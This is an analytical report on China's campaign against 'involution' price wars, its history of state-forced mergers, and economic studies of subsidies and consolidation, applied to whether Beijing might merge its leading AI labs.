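Chinese officials call this kind of ruinous price competition "involution". The Politburo warned against it in July 2024. A revised law that took effect in October 2025 created new offences covering below-cost pricing on online platforms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China*. In March 2026 the market regulator named online platforms, solar power, lithium batteries and electric cars as priorities for curbing involution, according to SMM's *Focus on Preventing and Curbing “Involution-Style” Competition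 in Key Industries and Sectors* (2026).

China's six largest makers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, wanted to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy roughly a third of the country's polysilicon capacity and leave it idle. In December 2025, polysilicon makers set up a company with 3 billion yuan to coordinate cuts, but according to pv magazine's *China’s first polysilicon consolidation steps unlikely to move prices in Q1* (2025), they hadn't settled who would pay for the rest or which plants would close.

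China's antitrust regulator stopped the polysilicon companies' consolidation plan on 6 January 2026. It considered the plan a way of controlling output and prices, and banned the companies from agreeing on production, sales or profit sharing, according to pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). Polysilicon futures fell 9 percent on 8 January and another 8 percent the next day.

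Trivium China's *SAMR backs mergers to curb “involution-style” competition* (2026) reports that in June the regulator began a six-month campaign that aimed, among other things, to support mergers as a remedy for price wars. The regulator seems to prefer mergers to price-fixing between separate companies, even though both reduce competition. It might treat Chinese AI labs the same way if they tried to end their price war by agreement.

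Officials then tried new standards for energy use and for how costs are calculated. These are meant to make below-cost sales easier to identify and to push weak factories out, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). In August eight polysilicon producers pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, 2026). By October they were meeting again to discuss how to stop below-cost sales and cut output.

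The campaign has achieved little so far. Liu Hanyuan, chairman of Tongwei, one of the largest producers, told the business newspaper Yicai in November that the results weren't significant and that the industry was using only about half its capacity. Polysilicon futures fell from 51,300 yuan a tonne on 9 January to about 32,000 in early December. Yicai found that 19 of 22 leading solar companies lost money in the first nine months of 2026. Larger companies have absorbed some small ones, but there is no sign yet of a merger big enough to change the balance of supply and demand.

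Falling demand is partly to blame, since Chinese solar installations fell by 53.9 percent in the first nine months of the year. Ownership probably matters too. pv magazine's *Why China is struggling to consolidate its PV industry* (2026) contrasts solar with coal and steel, where the government successfully cut capacity about a decade earlier. Many coal and steel companies belonged to the state, whereas most large solar manufacturers are private and have owners who hope that a competitor will close first. Almost all the leading AI labs are also private.

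### Cars choose partnerships over mergers

Carmakers now face a price war like the one in solar. They earned a margin of only about 1.5 percent on making vehicles in the first five months of 2026, according to *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"* (Zhou, 2026). More than 80 car companies and 130 brands remain, although the ten largest groups sell 84.2 percent of all vehicles.

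The central government first tried to fully merge two state-owned carmakers, Changan and Dongfeng, whose parent companies announced restructuring talks in February 2025. It dropped the plan in June after the governments of Chongqing and Wuhan, where the companies are based, disagreed with it, according to TechNode's *China shelves restructuring plan to merge Changan and Dongfeng* (2025). Instead, it made Changan's parent a separate state company. Caixin Global's *Scrapped Merger Upends China's State Auto Overhaul* (2025) called the decision a retreat from the ambitions of SASAC, the agency that oversees state-owned companies. If two city governments can help stop a merger between companies that the central government owns, those of Hangzhou and Beijing could probably delay one between DeepSeek and Moonshot.

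In September 2026 nine ministries issued a plan that calls for more mergers, including across regions. Companies have so far preferred looser deals, as Yicai's *四大动作，四种路径* (2026) describes. The state carmaker FAW agreed to buy about 5 percent of Leapmotor, a private maker of electric cars, without taking over its management. Geely put its battery-swapping business and 640 million yuan into Nio's charging company for a 30 percent stake, while both kept selling competing cars. Changan combined the planning, finance and personnel departments of two of its own brands but kept the brands separate.

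Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association expects more deals like Geely and Nio's, because charging stations are expensive and don't depend on any one brand. Much the same is true of data centres, so AI labs under financial pressure could share them before sharing researchers or models.

### When Beijing merges rivals

| Case | What the state did | Domestic rivals left | Target | Later position |
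|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains, 2015 | Merged the two main makers | Almost none | End bidding wars abroad | Still the world's largest |
| Steel, 2016 | Merged two mills, then added others | Many | Cheaper ore, less capacity | Top ten at 43.6% in 2022, far below target |
| Ships, 2019 | Merged the two largest groups | Several smaller ones | Less capacity, better ships | Largest group, but with overlap in 2025 |
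| Rare earths, 2021 | Merged three of six groups | Several | Control over prices | Strong, as before the merger |
| Cars, 1980s and 1990s | Favoured a few producers | New private firms | Catch-up | Private firms overtook them |
| Great Dragon, 1995 | Merged several switch makers | Huawei, ZTE and others | Catch-up | Faded within a decade |
| Nuclear weapons, from the 1950s | Ran one national programme | None | Catch-up | Atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1967 |
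| C919, 2008 | Set up one company | None in that size | Catch-up | In service, far behind Airbus |

One reading of these cases is that Beijing lets rivals compete first and merges the survivors later. Trains fit this well, with fifteen years between the split and the merger, and so do ships, with twenty. Rare earth producers also competed for a long time, and the steel industry had been fragmented for decades before Baowu formed. By the time of the mergers, all of these industries had slowing growth or prices lower than officials wanted, and engineers had mostly settled how to make the product.

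The pattern is partly an illusion, because governments can only merge companies that already exist, and because it comes from looking only at industries where a merger happened. Solar companies have competed for years without a large merger. In consumer internet services, the business closest to AI, the regulator has sometimes protected competition. In July 2021 it blocked Tencent from merging two game-streaming companies, Huya and DouYu.

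Beijing has sometimes tried to consolidate an industry early. It centralised the nuclear programme and the C919 airliner from the start, and tried to limit the number of carmakers before it knew which would do well. China was far behind in all three cases, so the record doesn't rule out the claim that falling behind can lead to consolidation. But the mergers since 2015 were in industries where China was already strong, and most of the companies were state-owned.

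Chinese companies have competed seriously in language models only since 2023. If Beijing treated AI as it treated trains and ships, it would wait until the technology had settled and demand had slowed, which could take many years, though AI may mature faster than shipbuilding did. The price war could also lead officials to intervene earlier, but the campaign against involution suggests that they would start by regulating below-cost pricing and encouraging voluntary mergers. An early forced merger would be more likely if leaders came to see AI as they once saw the atomic bomb, as a single weapon the country had to have.

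SASAC can act sooner on the companies it already owns. At a meeting on 27 November 2026, it said central state companies had carried out more than 1,100 restructuring projects since the start of 2025. More than 380 were in emerging industries, including AI, according to Yicai. SASAC also told the companies not to choose the lead company simply by size. China Mobile and China Telecom both develop AI models, and merging those teams would not need a founder's consent. This would be the easiest AI merger for Beijing to order, but it would not change any of the ten leading developers.

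## Statistical studies of state support, mergers and competition

Case histories can make a helpful merger look harmful. Suppose a country's healthy industries will grow by 5 percent and its troubled industries will shrink by 10 percent. The government merges the companies in each troubled industry, and each merger helps a little, so these industries shrink by only 7 percent. The merged industries still do 12 percentage points worse than the healthy ones.

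Economists call this the selection problem. For example, the Chinese government responded to the shipbuilding crisis after 2008 by barring new yards and starting to favour selected ones, according to VoxChina's *Industrial Policy*. The yards would have had some bad years under any policy. Selection can also make a merger look more successful than it was. China's two train makers already ranked first and second in the world before they merged to form CRRC, so CRRC's size today isn't evidence that the merger helped.

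People also remember some cases better than others. British Leyland is famous because it failed at great public expense, and Airbus because it still sells aircraft. Few people outside China have heard of Great Dragon, which declined with little notice, and historians rarely write about planned mergers that never happened.

Statistical studies reduce these problems by comparing many firms, including obscure ones. But they cover three different questions: whether state support works, whether it should go to few firms or many, and whether forcing companies to merge helps. An answer to one doesn't settle the others, because a government could waste its subsidies and still gain from a merger.

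### Whether state support raises productivity

Companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges have had to disclose their cash subsidies since 2007. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2023) used these disclosures in *Picking winners?* to examine whether the money went to productive firms and whether it made them more productive. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour, capital and materials.

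The subsidies grew from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter and colleagues found that less productive firms tended to get more money, and that their productivity growth then fell. Subsidies for research or better equipment didn't raise productivity either, though subsidised firms employed more people. According to SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a Stanford summary of the study, a firm's size was the best predictor of its subsidies.

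The way firms get the money may be part of the explanation. Managers and consultants told the researchers that firms hire brokers who know the programmes and usually take a percentage of any subsidy they win. A firm can collect a research subsidy this way without changing its plans.

The study has two main weaknesses. Its data cover cash subsidies but leave out cheap loans, cheap land and government orders. Officials may also give money to firms they expect to struggle, in which case productivity would have fallen even without the subsidy. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive for this reason.

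A study's result can depend on which firms it compares. Innofund, a Chinese programme, gives grants to small technology companies. Branstetter and colleagues describe one study that matched grant winners with similar firms and found that the winners did better on patents, exports and sales of new products. Another team used the fund's internal records to compare firms just above and just below a funding cut-off, and found no gain in patents, survival or venture funding. The second comparison is more convincing because firms on either side of a cut-off should be nearly alike, whereas a matched firm may lack something that the fund's reviewers could see in the winner.

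Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, found that subsidies promoted innovation in high-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance. A government that mainly wants a stronger AI model might accept that trade-off.

The evidence from Japan and South Korea is just as mixed. Beason and Weinstein (1996), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan*, compared how much help Japanese industries received with how fast they grew between 1955 and 1990. They found that much of the support went to slow-growing industries, and they found no sign that it raised productivity. The selection problem biases this result against Japan's ministries, because aid to declining industries will look useless even if it slows the decline. The study also covers only a small number of broad industries.

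*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) studies a more sudden policy change, South Korea's drive to build up heavy industry and chemicals, which began in 1973 and was wound down after President Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979. It compares the targeted industries with other manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries grew faster and became better exporters, and the gains outlasted the policy. Industries that bought their products benefited too. The comparison can't rule out that Park's government chose industries that were about to grow quickly anyway, or that the drive held back other industries by drawing loans away from them.

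Lane's study of South Korea and Beason and Weinstein's study of Japan disagree less than they seem to. South Korea concentrated its help on industries it wanted to build, while Japan also spent heavily on industries in decline. Neither study examines whether the government should have merged the companies it helped.

### Few firms or many

Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, tested whether Chinese subsidies worked better when the state spread them across an industry. They started with about 1.5 million yearly records of medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, and kept the 1.07 million from firms with no foreign owners and at most a minority state stake.

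To measure how widely the state spread its money, they squared each firm's share of an industry's subsidies, added up the squares and subtracted the total from one. If one firm gets everything, the score is 0. If ten firms get a tenth each, it is 1 − 10 × 0.1², or 0.9. They left out each firm's own subsidy when calculating its score, so that a successful firm that attracted large subsidies couldn't create the result by itself.

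Productivity was about 3.9 percent higher when subsidies were spread perfectly evenly across firms than when one firm received them all. The difference was roughly 9 to 10 percent for tax breaks and 6 to 8 percent for cheap loans. The effect of spreading subsidies was about three times as large among younger firms, while giving more weight to large firms added nothing.

Aghion and colleagues also asked whether support works better in industries where firms already compete hard. They found no significant difference for subsidies, and tariffs in such industries tended to go with lower productivity. Their evidence for spreading money across firms within an industry is therefore stronger than their evidence for directing it to competitive industries.

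The same regressions show productivity rising and then falling as competition increases, an inverted U like the one found earlier in British industries. If competition, *c*, is measured as one minus the profit margin after capital costs, its estimated effect on productivity is *ac* − *bc*², which peaks at *c* = *a*/(2*b*). In one version *a* is 10.63 and *b* is 6.14, so the peak is at 0.87, or a margin of about 13 percent. In the other versions, the peak is at a margin between 7 and 14 percent. Most of China's independent AI labs lose money, which would place them well past the peak. But start-ups often lose money because they are investing, and factory margins in 2003 are a poor guide to the margin at which an AI lab would be most productive.

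The study's main weakness is that the subsidies were not assigned at random. Local officials may spread money widely where many firms are doing well and concentrate it where one large employer is failing. Leaving out a firm's own subsidy doesn't remove this selection. The productivity measure also mostly captures cheaper production of existing goods, whereas AI labs compete largely through new models.

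In the 1998–2007 data, firms had about 1 percent higher productivity in years when they received a subsidy. This also conflicts with the results of Branstetter and colleagues, who found that subsidies were associated with slower productivity growth among listed firms after 2007. The samples may explain the difference, since listed companies are larger and older, and many are state-controlled. Chinese subsidies may also have become less effective as they grew.

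In *Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025), Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur studied Chinese shipyards from 1998 to 2014 and reached a different conclusion about how many firms to support. Beijing didn't publish its subsidies, so they inferred what it cost Chinese firms to build ships, add capacity and open yards before and after support began. They then simulated the industry with and without each type of subsidy.

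One study of Chinese shipbuilding estimates that the state spent 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on support, more than two-thirds of it to help new yards open. China's share of the world market rose by over 40 percent, but each 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese yards. The support attracted small, inefficient firms, and many yards stood idle once demand fell.

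| Simulated policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| The full mix of subsidies | 18 |
| Subsidies for new yards only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Support for all yards after 2013 | 37 |
| Support for the best 56 yards after 2013 | 71 |

The last two rows concern the "White List" of yards that the government began to favour after the slump. Choosing the 56 most profitable yards would have nearly doubled the return on support, but only 31 of the 56 yards that officials chose were among them. Of the officials' choices, 65 percent were state-owned, compared with 55 percent of the most profitable yards. Officials made these choices in an industry with long production records and a mature technology, neither of which AI has.

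Even the ideal list returned less in profit than it cost, but Beijing may have had other reasons to pay. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the extra ships made freight cheaper and raised China's trade by about 5 percent a year. They also found that subsidies worked better when firms knew the support would end, ideally after three to five years, because permanent support kept weak yards open. This finding is consistent with the soft budget argument.

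These returns depend on the model, because the researchers inferred the subsidies and simulated the White List's effects from 2014 to 2050. They also chose the ideal list using the model's estimates of profit, which officials didn't have.

The shipbuilding study supports directing state aid to selected firms, while Aghion and colleagues favour spreading it more widely, but both approaches leave many firms competing. Even the selective shipbuilding list had 56 yards on it rather than a single champion. Together, the studies suggest supporting several good firms without paying weak ones to enter. For AI, that might mean giving several established labs access to chips while letting cities stop funding new labs. Neither study shows whether the right number of labs is three or ten.

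### Forced mergers

The effect of forced mergers matters most for judging a single Chinese AI project, but it is also the effect with the least evidence. Measuring it well requires a government to force some companies to merge while leaving similar ones alone, which seldom happens. China's cigarette industry is an exception.

In May 2002 the state tobacco regulator ordered state-owned factories making fewer than 100,000 cases of cigarettes a year to close, and encouraged those making fewer than 300,000 to merge with larger ones. It aimed to increase scale and efficiency. The number of manufacturers fell from 340 in 1999 to 167 in 2006.

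Chinese farmers generally had to sell their tobacco within their own county, so the country had many separate leaf markets. *Market Structure, Oligopsony Power, and Productivity* (Rubens, 2023) compares the markets that lost manufacturers with those that didn't. The regulator chose factories by size rather than performance, which reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it, since small factories may differ in other ways.

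The consolidated markets didn't show the promised efficiency gains. Average factory productivity fell by 5 percent relative to unaffected markets, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But the prices manufacturers paid farmers for leaf fell by 50 percent compared with other markets, and the gap between what leaf was worth to a factory and what the farmer received widened by 37 percent.

Productivity at the province level fell by 42 percent relative to unaffected provinces, far more than in the average factory. Total output depends on how productive each factory is and on which factories get the leaf. A manufacturer that dominates its local market can hold down the price of leaf by buying less than it could profitably use, so leaf may not go to the factories that would produce the most from it.

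A merged AI lab might have power over researchers who can't easily leave the country, as cigarette makers had over captive farmers, and could pay those researchers less. The effect would be smaller if Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent stayed out of the merger and kept hiring. The cigarette industry is otherwise a poor model for AI, because it had no foreign technological leader to catch up with.

*Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (Hsieh and Song, 2015) is more favourable to consolidation. Its title was the slogan of a reform that began in the late 1990s, when Beijing put large state firms into industrial groups and closed or sold many small ones. Of about 50,700 state industrial firms in 1998, 7,600 were still under state control in 2007.

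Hsieh and Song used a survey of industrial firms to estimate how much each part of the reform added to industrial growth. Changes at surviving state firms and the creation of new ones together accounted for 21 percent of growth from 1998 to 2007 and 18 percent from 2007 to 2012. Closing and privatising state firms contributed about 3 percent in the first period and nothing in the second.

The calculation doesn't show how much of China's growth came from mergers, because the large firms also got new legal structures, shed surplus workers and faced more competition from private companies. The 21 percent also includes new state firms, which weren't necessarily products of mergers. Hsieh and Song warn that if China had only a fixed amount of capital to invest, the growth of state firms may have taken so much of it from more productive users that the net effect was negative.

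In a comment published with the paper, the economist Loren Brandt drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. Hsieh and Song assume that all firms in an industry combine labour and capital in the same basic way. When Brandt and colleagues allowed more variation, they found that productivity had grown more slowly at state firms than at other firms. Industries where the state was strongest in 1998 had the smallest gains in productivity by 2007 but the largest in profitability. Brandt also pointed out that China joined the World Trade Organization and rescued its banks in the same years, which makes it hard to credit any one reform.

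Rubens argues that some of the gains found in studies of Chinese consolidation, including Hsieh and Song's, may come from merged companies paying less for their inputs rather than producing more efficiently. Suppose a merged company uses its size to cut the price it pays for steel by 20 percent, so that steel that used to cost 100 million yuan now costs 80 million. A researcher who measures steel by spending will see output per yuan rise by 25 percent, although the factory works exactly as before.

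### Mergers and patents at state firms

Studies of factory productivity offer little evidence about research. Several other studies count patents after acquisitions by Chinese companies. Wu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *The impact of mergers and acquisitions on technological innovation in state-owned enterprises*, looked at 494 acquisitions by listed state firms between 2007 and 2019. They paired the buyers with similar state firms that made no acquisitions and compared the changes in their patent applications. If a buyer's applications rose from 100 to 130 while its match's rose from 100 to 110, the method would attribute 20 of the buyer's 30 extra applications to the acquisition.

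Applications rose after acquisitions, and rose more when the target was a private company than when it was another state firm. Wu and colleagues think the main reason is that private shareholders gained seats in management and pushed for better decisions. If so, an acquisition may help a state firm partly by making it more like a private one. China's independent AI labs are already private, so a state-led merger could make them more like state firms.

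Other studies have conflicting findings on state-owned buyers. *Research on the impact of enterprise mergers and acquisitions on technological innovation* finds that acquisitions raised innovation at private companies but made no significant difference at state-owned ones. A Durham University thesis, *Three essays on corporate finance*, finds that state-owned buyers did more research and filed more patents after a deal than private buyers. The studies use different samples and comparisons, and together they don't support a firm conclusion about state ownership.

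The patent studies have a more basic limitation as evidence about forced mergers, which is that they mostly describe ordinary acquisitions. Wu and colleagues excluded deals between companies under common control. China's two main train makers both belonged to the central government, so a study with this rule would probably leave out their merger and others like it. The number of central state companies fell from 196 in 2003 to 97 in 2019, largely through such mergers.

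Patents are also an uncertain measure of progress. Some Chinese subsidies reimburse patent fees or reward inventions, which gives firms a reason to file more applications even if their research has not improved. AI labs publish some of their best ideas and keep others secret, so patent counts might not show most of a merger's effect on their research.

### Joint research between competitors

The evidence on shared research is better than the evidence on forced mergers. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied many government-sponsored Japanese consortia, of which the VLSI chip project is the best known. They compared members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the consortium.

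Consortia produced more when their members had a lot to learn from one another and when they worked on basic research. They tended to produce less when members competed directly for customers, probably because companies are reluctant to teach their closest rivals. Firms and ministries chose which consortia to form, so some may have succeeded because their field was already promising.

These findings point in different directions for China's labs, because the labs have much to teach one another but sell very similar products. The findings therefore favour joint work on software for Chinese chips over joint work on the next model. A full merger would remove the rivalry that makes labs hold back in joint work, but it would also remove any extra effort that rivalry prompts. No estimate here shows which effect would be larger.

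### Data contracts and state investors in Chinese AI

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts from local governments. They compared companies whose contracts with police agencies gave access to large amounts of surveillance video with companies whose contracts offered much less. The first group went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers.

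The comparison is fairly strong because both groups had won government work, so the prestige of a contract can't easily explain the difference. The study shows that the state can help AI companies by sharing data only it has. The state did this through contracts with many companies, without merging them. But police video was unusually valuable for facial recognition, and China National Data Group may have nothing as useful to offer developers of language models.

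*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government venture funds in China with private ones. Government funds spread their investments more widely across the country. They backed companies that looked weaker when they invested, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors often invested in a company after the government had, especially when the company's home city was the government investor.

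The kind of company may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that subsidies to weak listed firms did no good. A young firm in a poor province can look weak because investors know little about it, while a large listed firm with low productivity usually has a longer record of performing badly. Aghion and colleagues also found the largest gains where support favoured younger firms. But the faster growth doesn't prove that government funds chose well, since a city that invests in a company can also help it grow with contracts and cheap land.

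Most of the companies in both AI studies are far smaller than today's frontier labs, and researchers can't simply apply the same method to those labs. There are only about ten leading developers, so after a merger researchers would have too few comparable labs to estimate what would have happened without it. State funds also played a different role at DeepSeek, which didn't need a signal from the government to attract private investors.
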